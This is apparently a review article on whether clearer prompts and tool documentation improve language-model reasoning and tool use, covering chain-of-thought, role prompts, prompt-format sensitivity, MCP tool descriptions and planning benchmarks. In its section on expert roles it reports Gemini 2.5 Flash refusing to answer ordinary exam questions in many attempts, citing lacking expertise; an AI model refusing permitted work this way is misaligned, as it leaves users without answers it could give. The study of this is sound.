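# Whether clearer prompts and tool documentation improve reasoning and tool use in language models

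## What makes a prompt or a tool description clearer

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. People use these models to hold conversations, work through problems that take many steps, and operate other software. Everything the model receives before it answers is its prompt. A typical prompt contains a system prompt, which is a developer's standing instructions for every conversation, followed by the user's request. It may also contain documentation for tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search or a database query, that another program runs when the model outputs a request for it. An agent is a model that a developer runs in a loop, so that it calls tools, receives the results and selects the next step.

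Because a model works from text, rewriting that text is an easy way to change what it does. *Define tools*, a guidance page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance". Researchers have tested such advice by rewording instructions, planting defects in documentation, adding and removing parts of it, and giving agents written guidance in real software projects. Their results are hard to compare without a fixed definition of "clearer", because people use the word for several quite different changes.

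### How a model comes to use a tool

Tool documentation has three main parts: a name, a tool description and a schema. The tool description explains in ordinary language what the tool does and how to use it. The schema formally lists the tool's parameters (the values a caller must or may supply) with their names, types and allowed values. Some developers add examples of valid inputs. Many tools reach models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that servers use to offer tools and their documentation to agents. The MCP specification's *Tools* page (2026) defines these fields and an optional schema for the tool's output.

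*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for Apple's third-quarter income for 2025. The agent's software fetches the names, descriptions and schemas of the available tools and adds them to the prompt with the question. The model picks get_financial_statement and fills in two parameters, the stock symbol AAPL and the statement type quarterly_income_statement. The software runs the call and adds the returned statement to the conversation. The model reads the statement and either answers or requests another call.

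Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, which other software carries out. When a developer defines a tool, the model receives the tool's documentation and results, but never its code. If that code rejects dates before 2010 and the documentation doesn't mention it, the model can find out only by trying. However, Anthropic trained its models on the exact schemas of a few common tools, such as those for running shell commands and editing files, so the models do not depend on the prompt alone to know how those tools work.

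Tool documentation is literally part of the prompt. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes how the company's software inserts tool definitions into the system message, where they take up space and the developer pays for them. Anthropic also builds a system prompt from the tool definitions and the developer's instructions. Experiments on prompts and experiments on tool documentation therefore change different parts of the same text.

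### Where unclear text causes errors

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) distinguishes three errors in choosing a tool. A model may invent a plausible name for a tool that does not exist, pick a real tool with a similar function (a text message when the user wanted an email), or pick an unrelated tool, such as create_user for a request to delete an account. Unclear text contributes most directly to confusion between similar tools. If two descriptions both read "search records", nothing in the prompt distinguishes them. Names can also collide. Two Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers may each offer a tool named search, so the protocol recommends a remedy such as prefixing the name with the server's identifier.

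A model that has picked the right tool can still call it wrongly. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) catalogues such failures, among them missing information, parameter names that the tool does not recognise, and values of the wrong type, range or format. Tools will often reject these calls. A wrong value that passes every formal check is worse. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks up the year in which a scientific work appeared. Asked about Newton's law of gravitation, an agent enters "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title, but the tool needs the full title of the book, *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. The agent supplies it when the description includes the words "full title". The user's request may also leave out a value that the tool needs. According to *Beyond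 the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, models tend to make up a plausible value in such cases when they should ask for it.

Developers can also make the text that a tool returns clearer. If a weather tool returns "22.5" without a unit, or a tool returns only an error code, the model has to guess what the result means. The Model Context Protocol gives an example of a better error message for a rejected travel date. The message states that the date must be in the future and includes the current date, which is all the model needs to correct the call. Clearer results don't help if the tool accepts a wrong input and returns a plausible but wrong answer. This is a silent failure, with no error, refusal or retry in the record.

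To choose the next step after reading the result, the model needs information about how tools depend on one another. In a shopping example from the same specification, one tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, and another uses that identifier to add an item to the basket. The protocol does not link the two calls, so the model must carry the identifier forward. If baskets expire after a day, the model can plan for that only if the description includes this limit. When the documentation omits such a dependency, a model may call the second tool first with an invented identifier, or stop before the work is complete.

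Many errors at these stages have causes other than the text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes runs in which the agent could not have known better because the brief was defective from runs in which it chose wrongly despite having adequate information. Better writing can repair a defective brief, but it is much less clear whether it also helps a model that already had the information it needed.

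### Four changes that people call "clearer"

Suppose a developer rewrites a tool description and the agent does better. Before crediting clarity, one should ask what changed.

In the narrowest sense, clearer text gives the same information in better words, so a patient reader could have worked out every fact in the new version from the old one. For example, the description of a stock-price tool discussed below includes the phrase "Intraday data cannot extend last 60 days". Replacing it with "Prices within a single day are available only for the last 60 days" probably adds no new facts.

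The "full title" fix does not pass, because it added information that the original description lacked about what kind of title the tool expected. Guo and colleagues hold the schemas fixed and change only the descriptions, yet many of their improvements also add information, such as a permitted range, a required format, or a warning about what the tool does not cover. So does the "intern test" that OpenAI recommends, in which developers consider whether a human intern could use the function correctly with only what the model has, and add the answers to any questions the intern would have to the prompt. This is sensible advice, but it supplies missing facts, so any resulting improvement in an agent does not show that wording matters.

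A developer can also change the format or length of the text while keeping the facts the same, for example by turning a paragraph into a list, moving a warning to the top, or cutting repetition. Advice on length varies. Anthropic suggests at least three or four sentences per tool, plus examples when the inputs are complex. OpenAI also recommends examples but warns that they may hurt the performance of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps without being asked. Examples are hard to classify because they usually add facts as well as change the format. An example input of "San Francisco, CA" makes the text longer and also shows that the tool expects a state.

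Finally, a developer can change the interface, meaning the set of calls the model can make, to remove opportunities for error without the model having to understand anything better. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* proposes replacing separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event with a single tool that finds a free slot and schedules the event. OpenAI gives the example of a light switch with two parameters, "on" and "off", which allows a call that sets both to true. One parameter with two allowed values prevents this. OpenAI's strict mode forces the model's arguments to fit the schema, even if the developer has described them badly.

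A developer who edits a tool's wording can easily change its interface without noticing. For example, Anthropic advises developers to rename a parameter from `user` to `user_id`. The new name makes it clearer that the tool expects an identifier and not a person's name. But the name is also part of the schema, so the software behind the tool has to accept the new one.

### The Yahoo Finance price tool

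Hasan and colleagues surveyed hundreds of MCP tool descriptions and tested rewritten ones. Their paper opens with an illustrative scenario, not an experiment, that involves several of these changes at once. A team builds a finance assistant on a public Yahoo Finance server. The description of the server's tool for historical prices lists three parameters: the stock symbol, the interval between prices, and a "period" with fixed options such as one month, one year or the maximum. The entry for "period" includes the sentence "Either Use period parameter or use start and end", but the description never declares a start or end parameter or gives a date format. When users ask what happened around last March, the model requests a period of several years. The oversized responses slow the agent down and raise its cost.

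Hasan and colleagues then switch to a modified copy of the server. Its description replaces "period" with two parameters, start_date and end_date, each in the form yyyy-mm-dd. The model now requests only the dates it needs. They call the original fault "a specification problem in the tool description" and present the fix as a small change to that description.

The team changed more than this suggests. Glama's *get_historical_stock_prices*, a public directory entry for a tool with the same original wording, also shows the schema, which contains only the symbol, period and interval. A model could not have passed a start date however well it understood the wording. For a question asked in February 2026 about March 2025, even a careful human would have chosen one year, the shortest period that reaches back far enough, and received about 250 trading days of prices for a month that had 21. The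 scenario's windows of several years are wider than that, so some of the waste may still come from misreading the options. GitHub's *Ticker*, a wiki page for the yfinance library that fetches Yahoo's prices, lists start and end dates among the accepted parameters, so the limit came from the original server, which did not pass them on.

The team could have improved the text without changing the interface. Deleting the mention of "start and end" would have removed a misleading detail. Adding "this tool cannot fetch an arbitrary range, so choose the shortest period that covers the date" would have given the model useful information and might have prevented the worst requests. Neither edit would have let the model fetch only March. The actual fix combines new parameters, a new fact about the date format and a shorter text, so comparing results before and after cannot show how much each change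 helped. The fix may also make some requests harder, because without "period" the model must know today's date and work out both ends of the range to get the last month of prices.

### What the measures count

Both versions of the price tool can lead to a correct answer, so the success rate might not show the difference between them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the success rate is the share of those tasks that an agent completes correctly under that rule. Differences between success rates are best given in percentage points. A rise from 60% to 66% is six points, although it is also a relative gain of 10%.

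The number of calls measures how often the agent used its tools. The number of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, measures how much the agent read and wrote, and determines most of the bill. One can rise while the other falls. Merging three tools into one reduces calls even if the model reasons no better, while a richer description may lead an agent to check its work, which takes more calls but may raise its success rate. Long documentation adds tokens repeatedly because the software sends it again with each request. Ten tools with 200 tokens of documentation each add 12,000 tokens to a task that takes six requests, though a discount for stored text may lower the price.

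### Why small gains per step can matter

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, the steps succeed independently, and the agent can never repair an error, it completes a k-step task with probability p^k. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 then raises the chance of completing a five-step task by 18 points, from 59% to 77%.

| Steps | Success at p = 0.90 | Success at p = 0.95 | Gain in percentage points |
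|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 18 |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 25 |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 24 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 7 |

The gain peaks at about 13 steps and then shrinks, because both agents nearly always fail at very long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) instead calculates how long a task can be before success falls to a chosen rate s. Solving p^H = s for the length H gives H = ln s / ln p. For a success rate of one half, H is between six and seven steps at p = 0.90, between thirteen and fourteen at 0.95, and about 69 at 0.99. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length an agent can manage.

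Real agents violate both assumptions. Their errors are correlated. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that a step is much more likely to be wrong just after a wrong step than after a correct one. Correlation can raise the success rate well above p^k. In the extreme case, an agent that gets every step right in 90% of tasks and every step wrong in the other 10% is right on 90% of steps and completes 90% of tasks, however long they are. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) finds that agents complete long chains of dependent calls more often than the product of their single-step rates predicts, though part of the gap may arise because its grading does not recheck every intermediate step. Unclear documentation is a plausible source of correlated errors, because the same misleading sentence is in the prompt at every step.

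Agents can also recover from errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy model in which a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run that carries an error has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs an error, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, about 60% survive. A description that prevents a wrong call raises p, while an error message that explains how to correct the call raises the chance of repair, which the formula p^k leaves out.

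## Experiments that reword instructions for reasoning problems

The simplest way to test wording is to keep a question fixed, change only the instruction, and compare how often the model answers correctly. Arithmetic word problems and multiple-choice exams suit this design because each question has a known answer and the model needs no tools. The first such experiments, in 2022, produced large gains in accuracy, and developers still use the resulting prompts. But the models have changed since then, and the successful instructions did not work by making the question clearer.

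### Asking a model to show its working

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it through examples. The standard prompt at the time opened with a few solved problems, each with a question and an answer but no reasoning. Wei and colleagues wrote out the reasoning in eight of these examples and left the test question unchanged. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest models they tried. Models with far fewer than 100 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did not benefit, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. On problems that needed only one step, accuracy improved very little or fell.

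Three variants helped to show why the method worked. In the first, the model wrote only an equation before answering, which helped little on GSM8K. In the second, it wrote a row of dots as long as that equation, to test whether extra computation was enough. In the third, it gave its reasoning after the answer. The second and third variants did no better than the ordinary prompt, so the steps had to contain actual reasoning and come before the answer. The style of the reasoning mattered much less. Three people independently wrote reasoning for the prompt, one of them also in a terser version, and every set beat the ordinary prompt by a wide margin.

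In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the worked examples and added one sentence, "Let's think step by step". On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% without the sentence and 78.7% with it. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 30 points, from 10.4% to 40.7%. For comparison, they quote Wei's figures for Google's PaLM, whose GSM8K accuracy rose from 17.9% to 56.9% with eight worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, adding the sentence lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

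One of Kojima's results bears on a later dispute over grading. The team ended the prompt with a phrase such as "The answer is" so that a program could read the final answer. Without any request to reason, the model scored 12.7% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, with one such phrase and 54.3% with another. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the lower score probably reflects replies that the program could not read as yes or no.

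Other researchers soon looked for better sentences. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) compared several on MultiArith with the same OpenAI model. Kojima's sentence scored 78.7%, and a longer one found by automatic search, beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way", scored 82.0%. "Let's think" on its own scored 57.5%, which was still 40 points higher than having no request at all. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) noted that a model may still produce wrong steps when a problem is complex. Its replacement sentence tells the model to understand the problem, devise a plan, and then carry it out step by step.

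None of these sentences adds a fact about the problem or makes the question easier to understand. A request to reason changes what the model does before it answers, so the 2022 gains are evidence about the effect of working through a problem in writing and provide little evidence about clarity. Comparing different requests is closer to a test of wording, and those differences were smaller, though the 25-point gap between "Let's think" and the best sentence is still large.

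### What the request adds on newer models

In the Wharton School report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the request to think step by step on eight later models. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each model every question 25 times per condition. They told the model to "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking" in one condition and to "Think step by step" in another, and added no instruction in a third.

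Among the five non-reasoning models, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy over the direct prompt by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. Among the three reasoning models, accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini but fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requests with the step-by-step prompt took 35% to 600% longer (5 to 15 seconds) for the non-reasoning models and 20% to 80% longer (10 to 20 seconds) for the reasoning models.

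Even the larger gains need careful interpretation, because the direct prompt forbids the model to reason, which few users would do. Meincke and colleagues report that many of the models wrote out some steps when they received no instruction, and that asking those models for steps had little effect. The condition without an instruction also dropped a rule about how to format the answer, so it differs from the other two in more than one respect. The same caution applies to a small test in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), in which GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions rose from 42% to 90% when the prompt asked for reasoning instead of a direct answer. The request gave no consistent advantage on three other benchmarks. Written reasoning therefore remains very valuable for arithmetic in a model of this kind, but asking for it helps only if the model would otherwise have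 skipped it.

Meincke and colleagues asked each question 25 times and measured both average accuracy and the share of questions that a model got right every time. The step-by-step prompt generally improved average accuracy. It raised the share of questions always answered correctly by 10.1 points for Sonnet 3.5 but lowered it by 17.2 points for Gemini Pro 1.5, a drop that a single run would not have shown. Average accuracy can rise while this share falls. Suppose a model that answers directly gets one question right in all 25 attempts and another in none. With step-by-step reasoning, it gets the first right 24 times and the second 10 times. Its average accuracy rises from 50% to 68%, but the share of questions it always gets right falls from half to none. That share may matter more than the average to a developer who needs the same correct answer every time.

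### One internal switch for several wordings

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models to find out why the exact request would matter so little. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of numbers called features, nearly all of which are zero at any one time. They compared the features under a direct prompt and a step-by-step prompt on 1,000 GSM8K questions, and picked out those that changed most.

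They then kept the direct prompt and artificially raised one feature while the model produced the first piece of its reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, this alone raised GSM8K accuracy from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% achieved with the step-by-step prompt. Suppressing 25 such features in another model, Qwen3-4B, cut its accuracy with the step-by-step prompt from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its replies stayed about as long.

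A comparison of prompts on Llama-3.1-8B included three that told the model to think carefully, to explain how it got the answer, or to solve the problem carefully, without mentioning steps. All three activated the same feature as the step-by-step prompt, some more strongly, and reached similar accuracy. Another prompt, which had the model restate the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without calculating anything, activated the feature less than the direct prompt did. This suggests that the feature reflects more than step-by-step phrasing.

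On this account, a request to reason works like a switch that several phrasings can turn on, and refining the phrasing further makes little difference. This fits the remark by Meincke and colleagues that other versions of their step-by-step prompt made a negligible difference. It would also explain why reasoning models gain so little, since their training has already turned the switch on. However, He and colleagues compared wordings on only one small model and one benchmark. In a separate check on 200 questions, the correlation between the feature's activity and the type of prompt was just 0.14, and the feature did not predict which answers would be correct. The older results for "Let's think" also suggest that not every model responds equally to every phrasing.

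A token limit may explain why their results on GPQA seem to contradict the Wharton report. The step-by-step prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 41.9% to 19.7%, but its replies averaged 495 tokens with little variation, and those of the two Qwen models averaged 508 and 510. Lengths clustered just below 512 suggest that a limit cut off many replies before the answer. A reasoning model that averaged about 3,600 tokens on the same questions improved from 34.3% to 42.9% with step-by-step reasoning.

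### Expert roles and structured instructions

Another popular instruction gives the model a role, such as "You are a world-class expert in Physics". *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), another report in the Wharton series, tested roles on six models. It used the GPQA questions and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Each model again answered every question 25 times per condition. The roles included experts in eight fields, a layperson, a young child, and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

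No expert role reliably improved any model's accuracy on GPQA, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved modestly with all five expert roles tested on that benchmark, including a gain of 8.9 points with the engineer role. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, was among the five models without a gain, but it improved by 9.8 points on GPQA in the role of a young child. A few odd results like this are unsurprising with so many combinations of model and role.

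Roles could do harm, though. On o4-mini, all three low-knowledge roles reduced GPQA accuracy. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to play an expert in the wrong field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. The instruction discouraged the model from using knowledge it had. The test's baseline is a weakness, because the standard system prompt already read "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly". The experiment therefore measures what a specific expert role adds to a flattering general one. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that people expected roles to help a great deal when language models first appeared, but that roles make less difference now.

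*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which covers logical reasoning and reading comprehension. The models answered under three prompts. The minimal prompt asked only for the answer. The structured prompt gave the model the role of an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and told it to identify premises and conclusions, reject each wrong option with reasons, and confirm its choice. The third prompt allowed only a letter as the reply.

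| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |

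No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the prompts. That doesn't prove there is no difference, so Ku also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference of more than two points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine tests, which compared each pair of prompts on both kinds of question and overall.

A model that scores 98.8% has almost no room to improve, but it could have done much worse, and the letter-only prompt didn't hurt its performance. These models reason before they begin the visible reply, so a rule about the reply doesn't affect the reasoning. When Ku switched that reasoning off, GPT-5 lost 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4 lost 2.5. The structured prompt didn't reliably help the two small models either, even though they had room to improve, but their results varied too much to pass any equivalence test. Some models may have seen the 1,037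 questions in training, which would make any prompt matter less, but their scores on 77 newly released questions were mostly similar.

The results on those 77 questions also show how easily a small sample can mislead. DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B scored 53.2% on them with the minimal prompt and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, a statistically significant difference. On the full set of 1,037 questions, the minimal prompt scored half a point higher. A developer who had tested only the 77 questions would have had good reason to believe that the letter-only prompt raised the score by 17 points.

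### Detailed and vague questions

*DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) reports large gains from more explicit prompts. GPT-4 wrote 30 problems with answers, then rewrote each problem in two progressively vaguer versions. The detailed prompts averaged 124 tokens and the vaguest 57. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 60% with the vaguest prompts to 83% with the most detailed, and o3-mini's rose from 34% to 68%. Accuracy rose 47 points on mathematical problems and 36 on logic puzzles, but only 8 on commonsense questions and 2 on decision-making scenarios.

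The vaguer versions were written under the instruction to "Keep the core question intact but remove guidance and constraints". Removing a constraint can change the correct answer. Suppose a problem about delivery times states that the warehouse closes on Sundays. Without that sentence, a model may answer the new question correctly and still fail, because the grader uses the answer to the original question. So the experiment mostly measures the value of the information removed, which would also explain why performance fell most in mathematics and logic.

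The size of the gains is also uncertain. Kim did not check the problems by hand, and GPT-3.5 judged the answers. The test has only 30 problems, six per category, so one problem changes the overall score by more than three points. Kim found that "Let's think step by step" added 10 points for o3-mini on the detailed prompts, while Meincke and colleagues measured a gain of 2.9 points using 198 questions with 25 attempts at each. On the detailed prompts, GPT-4 scored 88% with plan-and-solve prompting and 90% with the simpler step-by-step sentence, a difference of less than one problem.

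### Large effects from trivial changes of format

The results so far suggest that wording has little effect on strong models, but other studies have found large effects. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis that reviews this work, Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only features such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found differences of up to 76 points between equivalent formats. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that this result concerned open models that received a few examples in the prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test instances, and found that the choice of paraphrase could change which model performed better.

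Much of the sensitivity to prompt wording may come from how answers are graded. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, and graded the models in two ways. The older method, used for multiple-choice questions, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options as the next piece of text. The other method lets the model reply freely and uses a second model to judge whether the reply matches the correct answer in meaning.

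The older method can give misleading results when the template changes. One of the twelve templates requires the reply "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. A model about to write "I" gives all four option labels a low probability, so the most probable label may have little to do with its ability to answer the question.

Under the older method, Gemma-2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, scored from 25% to 90% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, depending on the template. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, was 0.28 under that method and 0.005, or half a percentage point, with the judge. (The paper also gives the range with the judge as 0.17. This is probably a misprint for 0.017, because twelve scores with a range of 0.17 would have a standard deviation of at least 0.03.) On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program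 that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave results as stable as the model judge's.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. They make a strong case for average scores on these benchmarks, but their data show more instability in the ranking of models. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.30 under the older grading method to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper's main figure for GPQA, 0.90, includes three commercial models that the older method could not grade.

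Rewording a prompt can also change the results on individual questions. Human annotators graded the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On 73% of questions, the reply was either always right or always wrong. On GPQA that share was only 52%, so for nearly half the questions at least one template changed the outcome. This doesn't show up in average accuracy because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Sadrieh found a similar pattern in four open models, where 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the combination of a particular phrasing with a particular example. A single phrasing was rarely the best or worst on every example. Basil and colleagues found that roles dramatically changed the results on individual questions, in both directions, while the averages barely moved. A developer who rewrites a prompt after seeing one failure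 may well fix that case and break another.

Some software also handles answers the way a strict grader does. If a program extracts an answer by its position or format, a correct reply in an unexpected form fails the user, even if a judge would accept it. A template that produces replies the program can read is therefore an improvement, even if the model's reasoning has not changed.

### Can a model grade the answers?

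Hua and colleagues' argument depends on their judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also one of the seven models under test. They repeated the ARC-Challenge analysis with GPT-4o-mini as judge and got nearly the same results, but that model was under test too. The human annotations provide better support. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the judge's agreement with the human majority was 0.92 overall. It was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but the humans' agreement with one another was barely higher there (0.69).

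A judge also works from an instruction, so its verdicts might depend on the instruction's wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested this on 25 model judges with pairs such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". Judges sometimes contradict themselves even when the wording stays the same, so the researchers ran each version twice and subtracted the disagreement between identical runs (the noise floor). Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them by enough to matter in practice. The effect was largest when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five.

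This weakens the case for model judges in general more than it weakens Hua and colleagues' result. Their judge had the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it. None of the four tasks that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested was that simple. Rating coherence, where they found the most problems, is very different from checking a reply against a known answer.

### Paraphrases and typing errors

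In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) distinguish between kinds of change that earlier work often lumped together. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and measured the drop in score from the original to the worst version of each kind. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 0.38 points to paraphrasing and 6.49 to errors within or between words, such as typos and missing spaces. GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66 points to paraphrasing and 9.32 to these errors. The open models they tested lost between 0 and 1.2 points to paraphrasing and between 7 and 9.5 to errors.

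All these numbers are larger than averages would be because they use the worst version of each kind. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so they could not separate the effect of the text from random variation between runs, and they describe their estimate of variability as an upper limit. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its fluent, standard prose may be easier for a model than what people write. Still, the difference between fluent paraphrases and damaged text is large and appears in nearly every model. GPT-5's loss of 5.66 points is harder to explain. Possible causes are minimal reasoning and format, since the prompt required an answer letter and some correct replies may have omitted it.

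Step-by-step reasoning did little to offset the effect of errors in the text. Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer mistakes overall when it reasoned this way, but the worst word-level errors still lowered its score by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without step-by-step reasoning. A judge model also rated the reasoning lower when the question contained such errors.

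## Experiments with instructions for planning and acting in steps

Planning differs from answering a single question because each action changes which actions are possible next. A model has to keep track of the situation and put its actions in a workable order. Written instructions might help more with planning, since a developer can often work out the order in advance. These instructions may give the model a procedure it lacked or restate one already in the prompt, but only a restatement tests whether clearer wording helps.

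### Stacking blocks

Two studies from 2024 are now mostly of historical interest because they tested models that are several generations old, but their designs are still instructive. One of them, *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), used Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which the model lists the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. In the main test, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order, so the model only has to find the bottom block and add the others one by one. The prompts showed stacks of 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems had between 3 and 20.

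The prompts differed in how general their advice was. One annotated each move with the position before it, the reason it was legal and the position after it. This format would suit almost any planning problem. Another used the same examples to explain a method for any Blocksworld problem, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. The most specialised prompt showed only how to build one stack from blocks already on the table. On 261 problems, GPT-4 scored 3.8% with no examples and 59.3% with the specialised prompt.

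Stechly and colleagues' results for the general method are better than their conclusion suggests. They conclude that worked reasoning helps only when it is very specific to the problem, and that the models match patterns rather than learn the procedure. But when the general method replaced the move-by-move annotations and the examples stayed the same, GPT-4's score rose from 6.9% to 51.3%, GPT-4-Turbo's from 15.3% to 37.1% and Claude 3 Opus's from 4.6% to 37.1%. Opus also scored higher with the general method than with the specialised prompt (24.5%). Including the procedure therefore made a large difference, though it added new information rather than clarifying what was already there.

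With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. The models may still have learned the method, because even a small chance of error at each block compounds over a tall stack.

Stechly and colleagues tested this explanation with nested arithmetic on single digits. Five models got all 118 possible single operations right, yet GPT-4-Turbo still failed more often as the expressions grew longer. The researchers infer that the model had not learned the algorithm. The inference is reasonable, but a long expression also requires the model to find the next operation and copy the rest correctly, and the test of single operations covers neither. Their task of joining the last letters of a long list of words gives better evidence of imitation, because chain-of-thought prompting produced answers with the right letters in the wrong order or number.

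### Which parts of a ReAct prompt matter

In 2022, Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with actions. Their tests included ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent types commands such as "go to cabinet 1" to find household objects and move, heat or clean them. The standard prompt contains two solved games of the same type as the test game, with short thoughts between the actions about what the agent has found and should do next.

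Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, changed these examples in several ways but did not change the test games. The table gives success rates on 134 games for the GPT-3.5 models and 60 games for the other two.

| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
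| None | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Order within each thought reversed | 28.3% | 42.5% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50.0% |
| Both examples from another type of game | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

Reversing the order of the sentences within each thought is the change closest to pure rewording, because "Now I find a spraybottle. Next, I need to take it" keeps its information when the two sentences are swapped. The reversal had no consistent effect. The largest changes were four games each for GPT-4 and Opus, in opposite directions.

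The stock phrase contained nothing about the task, and the GPT models did about as well with it or better. Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that the content of the reasoning hardly matters. But the score of Opus, the strongest model in the study, fell from 34 games to 18, so their conclusion fits the weaker models much better.

The similarity of the examples to the test had a far larger effect. All four models nearly always failed when both examples came from another type of game, even though the house and most of the actions were the same. Verma and colleagues argue that the models were adapting a matching example and doing little planning of their own. Some of the failures may have occurred because examples of moving objects don't necessarily show the command for heating one. But missing commands cannot explain why GPT-3.5-Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed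 how to move one object and the test required moving two, because both tasks use the same commands.

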